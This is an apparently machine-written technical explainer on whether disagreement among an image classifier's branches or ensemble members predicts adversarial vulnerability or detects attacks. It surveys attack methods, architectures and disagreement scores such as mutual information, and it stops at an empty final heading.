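# Prediction disagreement between sub-networks as a signal of adversarial vulnerability

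## Adversarial examples, margins and the two questions asked of disagreement

A neural network that classifies images can contain several sub-networks that each give a prediction for the same input. Sub-networks that run side by side are called branches. The network returns a single combined prediction, usually by averaging the branches' outputs. The disagreement score measures how much the branches' predictions differ on one input. Researchers have asked whether this score carries information about attacks, which are deliberate, barely visible changes to an input that make the network give a different answer.

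The idea of using disagreement among models to identify doubtful inputs is older than deep learning. In 1992 Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky proposed query by committee, a procedure for situations where labels are expensive. One trains several models on the same labelled data, shows them unlabelled inputs, and buys labels only for those on which the models disagree most. If models that fit the same data give different answers on a new input, the data do not determine the correct answer. This argument does not involve an attacker. A photograph may be doubtful because it is blurred or because the training data held few like it, and it takes an experiment to find out whether it is also easy to attack.

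### From class scores to a decision boundary

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with red, green and blue values for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, with three classes, logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.2 for "dog" and −1.0 for "ship" become probabilities of 0.67, 0.30 and 0.03, so the network predicts "cat".

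The margin is the predicted class's score minus the runner-up's, here 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. If we alter the image until the scores for "dog" and "cat" are equal, the margin is zero and the image lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the two leading classes tie. Altering the image slightly further in the same direction changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog".

The margin is a gap between the network's outputs, not the distance from the input to the boundary. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) proves that any change to the image that flips the label must move the logits by a length of at least the margin divided by √2. In the example this is 0.57, and the smallest such change lowers "cat" by 0.4 and raises "dog" by 0.4. The inequality does not determine how much the image has to change to move the logits that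 far. If a network's logits respond sharply to small changes in the pixels, even a large margin may give very little protection.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that they could fool every network they studied with changes a person could hardly see. Their comparison with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shows that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, made the digits barely readable but left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size left none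 correctly classified.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained adversarial examples using only a linear model. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of n input values, and the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction that raises the sum. If the weights have average size m, the output grows by ε × m × n, so the total effect increases with the number of values even though each moves by only ε. For a CIFAR-10 image and an ε of about 0.03, the output shifts by about 96m. Random noise has no such effect because its upward and downward pushes mostly cancel.

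The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how change is measured. The two most common measures are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the ℓ2 norm, which is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the most common one for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker shift every red, green and blue value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range.

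The choice of norm changes which attacks count as small. Moving all 3,072 values in a picture by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and turning only one black pixel white has a length of 1.73. The two changes are almost the same size in ℓ2, but in ℓ∞ the second is about 32 times larger. Neither norm exactly matches what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the same is true of every metric in common use.

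### How an attacker finds the change

Most attacks on image classifiers hold the network fixed and adjust the image to raise the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce by adjusting the network. Goodfellow et al.'s fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. It computes the gradient, which gives the direction that increases the loss for each input value, and moves every value by the full budget in that direction.

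x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, moves the image back inside the budget if the step took it outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, 2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore treated PGD as about the strongest attack possible using gradients alone.

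Both methods need the network's gradients, so they assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the network's structure and parameters. A black-box attacker lacks that access but can build the attack on a substitute network, and such attacks often transfer to the target. Transferred attacks can be much weaker than white-box ones. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and his colleagues trained for robustness kept 64% accuracy against transferred attacks and 46% against their strongest white-box attacks. When a defense uses a disagreement score, the attacker may or may not know about the score. An attack designed with that knowledge is called a detector-aware attack.

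### How close is the boundary?

For a given image, the minimal flipping perturbation is the size of the smallest change that alters the combined prediction:

d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the prediction on x + δ differs from the prediction on x

An input is attackable if d(x) is within the budget. This definition does not depend on the true label, so an image that the network already misclassifies can also be attackable.

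Nobody can compute d(x) exactly for a network of realistic size. Any change that alters the prediction gives an upper bound on d(x), but a failed attack gives no lower bound, because a better attack might have succeeded. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) estimated d(x) with an attack that tries to reach the boundary with as little change as possible. As a check, it compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated distance above 8/255 with the accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 the two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points on average, which is close enough for most purposes.

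When Kalita and Singh ran plain PGD on four CIFAR-10 networks with no special defence, it succeeded in 98% of cases at 4/255 and in essentially all of them at 8/255, so there is no point in predicting which images are attackable at 8/255 in such networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, for a broad family of convolutional networks with random weights, a single short gradient step flips the answer on a given input with probability at least 0.95. Trained networks differ from random ones, but the proof suggests that networks are normally easy to attack and that making them resistant takes work.

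The usual way to do that work is adversarial training, which means attacking the training images during training and teaching the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. The 19 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Ngnawé and colleagues examined kept between 37% and 68% accuracy under attack at 8/255, so each had plenty of both attackable and resistant images. Another approach is to grade images by d(x). In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) used ordinary networks and called an image attackable if a change below 0.05 flipped its predicted class, and robust if that took a change above 0.39. Images in between belonged to neither group.

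### AUROC

The usual measure of how well a score sorts cases is AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, three untouched images that can be attacked might have disagreement scores of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.08, and three that resist attack might have scores of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02. The attackable image has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.08 against 0.15, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a value near zero means that the score sorts the cases almost perfectly in the wrong order.

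A score with a fairly high AUROC can still produce many false alarms. Ngnawé and colleagues used the margin as a score for finding attackable images, and for one of the networks they studied its AUROC was 0.83. Catching 95% of the attackable images would have meant falsely flagging 83% of the resistant ones. For a more typical network, the AUROC was 0.95 and the corresponding false alarm rate was 23%.

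### One image, two questions

A disagreement score can be used to answer two quite different questions. Vulnerability prediction is the task of judging whether an attack on an untouched input would succeed. Its positive cases are clean images that are vulnerable to attack, and its negative cases are clean images that resist it. Attack detection is the task of judging whether an attacker has already altered the input, so its positive cases are attacked images and its negative cases are clean ones. Ngnawé and colleagues call the two tasks "very distinct", and a small example shows how much they can differ.

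This example uses invented numbers. A classifier has three branches and two classes, "cat" and "dog". Its disagreement score is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that the branches assign to "cat". Better formulas exist, but this one can be checked by eye.

| Input | "Cat" probability in each branch | Combined prediction | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo A, untouched | 0.90, 0.65, 0.52 | cat, 0.69 | 0.38 |
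| Photo B, untouched | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 | cat, 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Photo A after a PGD attack | 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 | dog, 0.98 | 0.02 |

Suppose that an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can flip photo A but not photo B. The score predicted this vulnerability well, since it ranked A far above B before the attack. But PGD keeps raising the loss after it crosses the decision boundary, until it runs out of steps. By then it has pushed photo A far into the "dog" region of all three branches, so they agree again and the score drops from 0.38 to 0.02. Someone using the score to detect attacks would accept the altered photo and, if anything, suspect the original.

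The score can also fail in the opposite way, detecting an attack it did not predict. Suppose photo C is attackable even though the branches give "cat" 0.96, 0.95 and 0.97. The score on the clean photo is only 0.02, which gives no warning. If the attack fools two branches but not the third, leaving 0.05, 0.08 and 0.90, the combined prediction flips to "dog" and the score rises to 0.85.

Where the attacker stops also matters. An attack on photo A that stopped just past the boundary might leave the branches at 0.70, 0.45 and 0.30, with a score of 0.40. An alarm set at 0.3 would catch it, but would also have gone off for the untouched photo. Distance to the boundary is ambiguous in the same way. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes an existing detector, A²D, that measures how much more an input would have to change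 to cross the boundary, on the principle that attacked images need less change than clean ones. An untouched but attackable image also needs only a small change, so a detector of this kind is likely to flag it by mistake.

Published results on simpler scores show a similar split. Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class sibling CIFAR-100. The margin on the clean image predicted attackability at 8/255 with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98 in all but two cases. Kalita and Singh tested the other task, detecting images that had already been attacked, with a score closely related to the margin, the probability of the predicted class. When they used low confidence to separate PGD-attacked images from clean ones on 14 undefended CIFAR-10 networks, the AUROC was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the largest budget,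 confidence was higher on the attacked image than on the clean one in about 98% of pairs, because PGD had driven the probability of the wrong class very high.

The two studies used different kinds of network, so they are not a controlled comparison. Reversing the score to treat high confidence as the sign of an attack would not fix the second result, because whether an attacked image gets unusually high or low confidence depends on the attack. Ngnawé and colleagues looked at images that an attack had moved only as far as the boundary, and these had unusually small margins.

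Kalita and Singh also tested something closer to disagreement between branches. They gave a single network six mildly altered copies of each image (slightly rotated, brightened, blurred and so on) and scored how consistent its answers were. On the same 14 networks, this consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83 at 2/255, compared with 0.37 for confidence. Confidence was slightly better at spotting ordinary mistakes on clean images, at 0.920 against 0.904.

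## Where the parallel predictions come from

Kalita and Singh obtained several predictions from one network by altering the image. Keeping the image fixed and varying the network is more common. Methods that do this differ mainly in how much computation the predictors share. Sharing more reduces the total computation but makes agreement less informative, because predictors that share most of their computation usually agree even when they are wrong.

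### Separately trained networks

The standard of comparison is an ensemble of separately trained networks. The networks have the same design and training data, but each starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different order. They end up about equally accurate and make partly different mistakes.

These networks share no computation, so the total computation grows with their number. In *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) timed a common image classifier, ResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10. One network took 0.632 milliseconds per image and was 96.0% accurate, while an ensemble of four took 2.536 milliseconds and was 96.6% accurate. Four thinner networks, each with half the usual number of filters, took 0.823 milliseconds together and reached 96.3%, so an ensemble of four need not take four times as long as a single network.

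### Branches that split from a common trunk

The alternative that needs the least computation is to run one network up to its last layer and attach several output layers, called heads. When Havasi and colleagues tested this, three heads took 0.636 milliseconds, almost the same as one, but their predictions were nearly identical on all test images. A design called TreeNet splits the network earlier, so the branches share the first two of its three large groups of layers and each has its own copy of the third. Three branches took 0.961 milliseconds, and their predictions varied more but were still clearly correlated.

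*ANDHRA Bandersnatch* (Daliparthi, 2024) splits the network repeatedly. The image passes through one block of layers, whose output goes to two blocks, then four, then eight. Each of the last eight blocks has its own head, and the branches never merge. Two heads whose paths separate at the last split share three of their four blocks, while two whose paths separate at the first split share only one. The training loss is the average of the eight heads' losses, so each head has to classify well by itself, and all eight losses update the first block.

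Running all eight heads requires computing 15 blocks, compared with 4 for a single path and 32 for eight separate networks. If the blocks take about equal time, this is roughly 3.8 times the compute time of one network. Sharing blocks saves much less memory, because the later blocks hold most of the weights and the network has eight copies of the last one. By a rough count, it stores seven times as many weights as a single path.

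Daliparthi studied accuracy and did not measure disagreement or test attacks, but the results give some indirect evidence that the heads differ. On CIFAR-100, the largest version reached 82.8% by majority vote, while its best single head reached 80.8%. A vote can beat its best member only if the members make different mistakes. The position of the splits also seems to matter. In networks with four heads, the vote beat the best head by 1.7 percentage points when the splits came early and by 1.0 when they came late.

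Many well-known networks have branches that merge again. These branches cannot be used to measure disagreement because they do not make predictions, but they can still learn to do different jobs. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) describes two branches in the first layer of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. One came to detect black-and-white edges and the other mostly colours. Both pass their results to shared later layers.

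### Full branches side by side

Branches can also be complete networks that share only the input and the training loss. In the model that Zhang, Shao and Salakhutdinov (2018) analysed in *Deep Neural Networks with Multi-Branch Architectures Are Less Non-Convex*, the output is the plain average of the branches' outputs:

f(x) = (1/I) · [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_I(x)]

Here I is the number of branches. The paper proves that the training problem becomes closer to convex, and so easier to solve, as I grows. Its measure of the remaining distance from convexity, divided by the same measure for the worst single branch, is at most 2/I. The paper says the result holds for "adversarial data", meaning an arbitrary data distribution and not attacked images.

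Unlike ANDHRA, this model applies the loss only to the average of the branches' outputs. Suppose there are two branches, and a positive output means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Outputs of 3 and −1 have the same average as outputs of 1 and 1, so they give the same loss, even though the branches in the first pair disagree. Training does not penalise this disagreement, so a disagreement score computed from such branches is hard to interpret.

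In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2022) introduced BORT, a defence with one shared convolutional layer followed by four complete networks. They trained the first branch together with the shared layer, froze that layer, and then trained the other three branches one at a time, with an extra loss term that pushes their internal features apart. At run time, BORT sends each input to one randomly chosen branch. Each answer therefore takes no more computation than one from an ordinary network, but there are no parallel predictions to combine or compare. Getting a disagreement score would require running all four branches, which takes about four times as much computation.

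### Several sub-networks inside one set of weights

Havasi and colleagues developed a method called MIMO, for multi-input multi-output, that produces varied predictions with almost no extra computation. They widened the network's first layer to take, say, three images at once, and gave the network three heads. During training, the three images are different, and each head is trained to classify a different one. The other two images contain no information about the right answer, so training pushes each head to ignore them. At run time, the network receives the same image three times and averages the three heads' predictions. With three sub-networks on CIFAR-10, prediction took 0.639 milliseconds and accuracy was 96.4%.

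It is not obvious that such heads use separate parts of the network, since nothing in the design divides the hidden layers. The authors tested this by looking at each unit's activation, meaning the number it computes before the non-linear step. With two inputs, they held the second image fixed, varied the first, and recorded the variance of the activation. They then averaged this over many choices of the second image:

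V₁(a) = average over x₂ of [the variance of a(x₁, x₂) as x₁ varies]

V₂(a) is defined the same way, with the two images exchanged. For example, suppose u and v are independent features of the first and second image, each with a variance of 1. A unit that computes 3u + 0.1v has V₁ = 9 and V₂ = 0.01, so it belongs to the first sub-network. A unit that computes u + v has V₁ = V₂ = 1, so the sub-networks share it. In the trained networks, almost every unit had a clearly non-zero variance for one input and a variance close to zero for the others.

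The variance test shows that the sub-networks use different units, but two sets of units could still compute the same function. The paper also compares the sub-networks' predictions and finds that they differ about as much as those of separately trained networks. Neither check involved an attacker. The variance test depends on putting different images into the slots, whereas in an attack the same perturbed image would enter every slot. The "robust prediction" in the paper's title refers to corruptions such as blur and frost.

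MIMO also needs a network with spare capacity. A standard ResNet-50 was too small to hold two independent sub-networks for ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes. Giving both slots the same image 60% of the time in training improved accuracy, which lets the sub-networks share features. As that proportion approaches 100%, the sub-networks become highly correlated and the benefit of averaging them disappears.

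### Variants of one trained network

A trained network can also produce several predictions. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random selection of units at each step, and it is normally disabled after training. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at run time. The network processes the same image perhaps 20 times, with a new random selection of units switched off each time. The average of the outputs is the combined prediction, and their spread is a measure of uncertainty. In a layer of 512 units with a dropout rate of 10%, each pass switches off about 51 units. All the passes use the same weights, but each needs its own computation from the first dropout layer onwards, so sampling takes much less computation when dropout is used only near the end of the network than when it is used throughout.

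Another option is to make slightly altered copies of the network, for example by adding a little random noise to its weights or exchanging two units in a layer. When used to detect attacks, this is called mutation testing. The alterations must be large enough that the copies sometimes disagree but small enough that they still classify well, so researchers normally discard copies that have lost much accuracy on clean images. This method needs no further training, but each copy needs its own forward pass.

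BatchEnsemble, which Yeming Wen, Dustin Tran and Jimmy Ba published in 2020, trains the alterations instead of drawing them at random. Its members share one large weight matrix per layer, and each member rescales that matrix with its own two short vectors. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the shared matrix has 262,144 weights and each member adds only 1,024 numbers. This saves memory, but in tests by Havasi and colleagues, a four-member BatchEnsemble took 2.552 milliseconds per image, slightly longer than four separate networks. Its members' predictions were also more alike than those of the separate networks.

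Finally, one can attach classifiers at successive depths of a single network. Some designs include them to help training, though Daliparthi notes that their predictions are often discarded afterwards. Others keep them so that the network can stop early on easy images. Computing all their predictions takes little more than one forward pass, and one can train the classifiers on top of a frozen network. The drawback is that a classifier near the input works with less processed features and makes more mistakes, so it will often disagree with the final one simply because it is less accurate.

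### Sub-networks with different jobs

In the methods above, every predictor does the same task on the same data. A mixture of experts gives its sub-networks different specialities and adds a small network, the gate, that sets how much weight each one gets for a given input. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner, 2024) studies a system with two experts that label every pixel of a traffic scene, one trained on city streets and the other on highways. Both experts run on every image, so the system needs about twice the compute of one network, plus the gate. In many language models, the experts are small parts of a layer and only a few run at a time. This takes much less compute, but those experts do not give predictions of their own.

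Disagreement is harder to interpret when the experts are specialised. On a mixed test set, the city expert scored 49.6 out of 100 for overlap between predicted and true regions, and the highway expert scored 22.4. A plain average of their outputs scored 43.5, worse than the city expert alone, while a gated mixture scored 49.9. If the two experts disagree about a city street, it is most likely because the highway expert was never trained on city streets. A sensible disagreement score would at least have to account for the gate's weights.

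In *Deep learning in a bilateral brain with hemispheric specialisation*, Rajagopalan, Rawlinson and colleagues (2022) trained one network on the 100 fine classes of CIFAR-100 and another on its 20 coarse classes, then froze both and trained two new heads on their joint features. With ResNet networks, this reached 71.4% accuracy on the fine classes, compared with 72.2% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks of the same total size. The two networks choose from different labels, so one cannot compare their answers directly. One could keep their original classifiers and check whether the fine class belongs to the coarse class, so that "seal" from one and "vehicle" from the other would count as a disagreement, but the paper does not test this.

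### Why one perturbation can move every branch

A shared trunk limits how much the branches' predictions can differ under attack. If h(x) is the trunk's output for image x and gₖ is the k-th branch, that branch predicts gₖ(h(x)), which depends on the image only through h(x). If an attacker alters a photo of a cat until the trunk's output matches its output for a photo of a dog, every branch will give the same answer it gives for the dog, however much the branches differ from one another.

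An attacker rarely needs the branches to match exactly. Suppose the trunk passes two features, p and q, to both branches, and the margin of "cat" over "dog" is 2p + q in one branch and p + 2q in the other. With p = q = 0.5, both margins are 1.5. A perturbation that lowers both features by 0.6 brings both margins to −0.3, so both branches change to "dog" and the disagreement score need not rise.

Separate networks have no common h, so the attacker needs a perturbation that works through several different sets of features, which is harder but often possible. Huang and colleagues attacked each of BORT's four branches and tested the resulting images on all of them. Accuracy was 87.5% without an attack. The attacks reduced it to about 51% on average for the targeted branch and about 65% for the other three. Nearly two-thirds of the drop in accuracy therefore carried over, even though the branches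 share only one layer and Huang and colleagues had trained them to differ. The shared layer is probably not the main reason, because attacks built on an entirely separate network still reduced the four branches' accuracy to between 52% and 63%.

An attack is easier when the attacker can target the combined prediction directly. In experiments by Pavlitska and colleagues, ten steps of PGD with a budget of 0.05 cut the score of every ensemble and mixture by at least 93%, even though the two experts were trained separately on different data.

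### How branches collapse to the same answer

Branches can also become nearly identical without an attacker. Several heads might each be one linear layer on top of a frozen trunk. If they train on the same labels with the usual classification loss and a small penalty on large weights, the problem is convex and has exactly one best solution, so every head will move towards it from any random starting point. Heads with more layers are not guaranteed to reach the same solution, but they still share features, labels and a loss, and nothing in the training rewards them for being different. If the trunk is training too, it will tend to learn features that suit all the heads.

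*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026) calls this diversity collapse and tests a remedy in spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief all-or-nothing pulses. The paper uses "pseudo-ensemble" to mean several small heads on one frozen trunk. The networks classified satellite images, and the experiments tested whether disagreement among the heads could identify images from other sources, a task known as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The experiments included no attacks, so the results are evidence about how varied the heads are, not about whether their disagreement predicts vulnerability or detects attacks.

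The researchers first looked for images on which separately trained networks disagree. Blurring raised the mutual information score, which is zero when all predictors give the same probabilities, from 0.023 on clean images to between 0.26 and 0.29. They then blurred about 30% of the training images. They trained all heads to give the right label on clean images, but on blurred ones they ignored the label and rewarded the heads for giving different answers. This reward is mathematically the same as the mutual information score.

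The table gives the AUROC for one network type, Spikformer, on one set of unfamiliar aerial photographs. The first score is low confidence in the combined prediction, and the second is mutual information.

| System | Trunks run | AUROC, low confidence | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 5 | 0.948 | 0.952 |
| Three trunks, five ordinary heads each | 3 | 0.951 | 0.933 |
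| Three trunks, five heads trained to differ on blurred images | 3 | 0.971 | 0.960 |

The ordinary heads match the ensemble when the score is confidence but do worse when it depends on disagreement, as one would expect if the heads on each trunk mostly repeat one another. Training the heads to differ more from one another closed the gap and lowered accuracy on the satellite images by only 0.1 percentage points. The system with three trunks needed about 38% fewer parameters and 40% fewer trunk evaluations than five separate networks.

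The gains were smaller for the second network type, a spiking ResNet, where the mutual information AUROC rose from 0.913 to 0.927, and they did not hold for every measure. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the ResNet heads trained to differ let through 39% of unfamiliar images that resembled the training classes, compared with 36% for ordinary heads. The evidence for collapse is also indirect, because Anumasa and colleagues infer it mainly from detection results. Havasi and colleagues offer more direct evidence of the same problem, since they found that plain heads gave nearly identical predictions.

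In the same experiment as the table, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.859 when the predictions came from dropout sampling on a single Spikformer, and 0.947 when they came from five heads trained to differ on a single trunk. At least on this task, random dropout masks were a poor substitute for predictors trained to differ.

### The options compared

The prediction times below are multiples of the time one ordinary network needs. Those for separate networks, MIMO, BatchEnsemble, TreeNet and plain heads come from the CIFAR-10 timings by Havasi and colleagues, and the others are estimates based on the designs.

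| Source of the predictions | Independence | Cost at run time | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained networks | Highest; no shared computation | 4.0 for four | Yes, every network |
| Full branches with an averaged output | Separate weights, but a joint loss | About 1 per branch | Yes |
| BORT | High; one shared layer | 1 for an answer, about 4 to compare all branches | Yes |
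| MIMO | Close to separate networks if capacity allows | 1.01 for three | Yes |
| Mixture of two full experts | High, but the experts have different specialities | About 2 | Yes, experts and gate |
| Bilateral network | High, but the halves use different labels | About 2 | Yes |
| BatchEnsemble | Moderate | 4.0 for four | Yes |
| Branches from a trunk (TreeNet, ANDHRA) | Moderate; lower the later they split | 1.5 for three, about 3.8 for eight | Yes |
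| Heads on one trunk | Very low unless trained to differ | 1.01 for three | Only the heads, if the trunk is frozen |
| Classifiers at successive depths | Low; later ones build on the same features | Slightly above 1 | Only the added classifiers |
| Dropout masks | Low; same weights throughout | Up to 1 per mask | No, if the network was trained with dropout |
| Altered copies | Low; all start from the same weights | About 1 per copy | No |

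## Turning disagreement into a number

Whatever the source of the predictions, each input has a table of probabilities, with one row per branch and one column per class. A disagreement score reduces this table to one number. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), treats the method that produces the predictions and the measure that summarises them as separate choices, because a score that uses only the predictions works with any set of branches. The choice of score still matters because different scores can rank the same images differently.

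For the two example inputs below, the numbers are the probabilities that three branches assign to "cat". The only other class is "dog".

| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Input B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The average prediction is 70% "cat" for both inputs, so any score that depends only on the average, such as confidence, is the same for A and B. A disagreement score has to use each branch's individual prediction. In the formulas below, M is the number of branches, K is the number of classes, pₘ is the list of probabilities from branch m, and p̄ is the average of these lists.

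### Comparing labels

The simplest scores keep only each branch's top class. Pairwise disagreement is the share of branch pairs whose labels differ:

pairwise disagreement = (pairs with different labels) / (M(M − 1)/2)

The labels for input A are "cat", "cat" and "dog", so two of the three pairs differ and the score is 2/3. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only if every branch picks a different class.

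The variation ratio is the share of branches that did not vote for the most popular class:

variation ratio = 1 − (votes for the most popular class) / M

The variation ratio is 1/3 for input A. With K classes it cannot exceed 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two classes, and it does not depend on how the minority votes are divided. For five branches, a 3–2 split and a 3–1–1 split both have a variation ratio of 0.4, but their pairwise disagreement is 0.6 and 0.7 respectively.

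When one network is a natural reference, one can count how many of the others depart from it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, do this with slightly altered copies of a trained network:

label change rate = (copies whose label differs from the original network's) / (number of copies)

The rate runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the choice of reference. For input A, it is 0.5 if branch 1 is the reference and 1 if branch 3 is. It doesn't measure whether the copies agree with each other. If the original label was "cat", ten copies that all predict "dog" and ten that are split across five other classes both give a rate of 1. The rate also depends on how much the copies are altered. On correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, the average rate was 2.2% when Wang and colleagues altered 0.3% of the network's units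 and 7.3% when they altered 0.7%.

Scores based on labels are easy to interpret, but they can change abruptly. Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022) note in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks* that a slight difference in the outputs can change the top class. Two branches that give "cat" 0.51 and 0.49 count as disagreeing completely, while two that give it 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreeing completely.

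### Comparing probabilities

Variance avoids the jump. For each class, one takes the average squared distance of the branches' probabilities from their mean, and then adds up the classes:

variance score = Σₖ (1/M) Σₘ (pₘₖ − p̄ₖ)²

Here pₘₖ is the probability that branch m assigns to class k. For input A, the probabilities of "cat" differ from their mean by 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4, which gives a variance of 0.08. "Dog" has the same variance, so the score is 0.16. The score for input B is 0.

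Papers scale this score in different ways. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which uses ensembles to forecast El Niño, sums over the classes, as above, so the score runs from 0 to (K − 1)/K. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) averages over the classes instead, which halves the score for input A and lowers the maximum for ten classes from 0.9 to 0.09. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M, another common choice, would raise A's summed score to 0.24. These choices don't change the ranking of inputs for a given set of branches, but a threshold copied from one paper may be useless with another paper's formula.

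Variance underweights disagreement about unlikely classes. Toure and Stephens (2026) point out in *Not Just How Much, But Where* that a class with an average probability of 0.01 can have a variance of at most about 0.01, however much the branches differ. Two branches that give a class probabilities of 0 and 0.02 have the same variance as two that give it 0.49 and 0.51, although the first pair is much further apart in relative terms.

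### Mutual information

The most widely used score starts from entropy, a measure of how spread out a list of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability, and it is largest, at ln K, if all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Some papers use base 2 and report bits, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. The mutual information score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the branches' predictions:

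I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

For both inputs, the averaged prediction is 0.7 and 0.3, and its entropy is 0.611 nats. The mutual information is this entropy minus the average entropy of the branches, which differs between the two inputs. On input A, branches 1 and 2 each have an entropy of 0.325 and branch 3 has 0.611, so the average is 0.420 and the mutual information is 0.611 − 0.420 = 0.191 nats. On input B, every branch has an entropy of 0.611, so the mutual information is 0.

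The score therefore separates branches that contradict each other from branches that are equally unsure. Smith and Gal give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. If every branch splits its probability between the two, the averaged prediction has high entropy but the mutual information is low. The score is useful for ignoring ambiguous images, but it can mislead someone who wants to know how close an image is to the decision boundary. The averaged predictions for inputs A and B are equally close to a tie, yet B scores 0.

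The same number has a second definition, which makes its link to disagreement clearer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one list of probabilities is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

It is 0 when the lists are identical. The Jensen–Shannon divergence of several equally weighted branches is their average KL divergence from the mean:

JS = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄)

This equals the mutual information score because ln(pₖ/qₖ) = ln pₖ − ln qₖ. Averaged over the branches, the ln pₖ part gives minus the branches' average entropy, and the −ln qₖ part gives the entropy of p̄. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) state this identity for ensembles of any finite size in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. On input A, branches 1 and 2 are each 0.116 from the average and branch 3 is 0.339 from it, so the mean is again 0.191. Branch 3, the dissenting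 branch, contributes about 59% of the total. In a gated mixture of experts, the identity still holds if the gate's weights replace 1/M throughout.

Mutual information cannot exceed the smaller of ln K and ln M. Smith and Gal add that it cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction either, so a confident combined prediction always has a low score. If the average is 98% "dog", the mutual information is at most 0.098 nats.

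Variance and mutual information often behave alike, and Smith and Gal explain why. If one expands the logarithms in the mutual information as a series, the leading term is the variance summed over classes, which for input A is 0.16 against an exact value of 0.191. Toure and Stephens expand the entropy instead and get a weighted sum:

I ≈ ½ Σₖ (variance of class k) / p̄ₖ

For input A, this gives ½ × (0.08/0.7 + 0.08/0.3) = 0.190. The close match to the exact value is partly luck. If the branches gave "cat" 1, 1 and 0, the approximation would be 0.50 and the exact value 0.64. Dividing by p̄ₖ restores weight to unlikely classes, and the separate terms show which class the branches disagree about. For input A, "dog" contributes 0.133 and "cat" 0.057.

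### What the score does not measure

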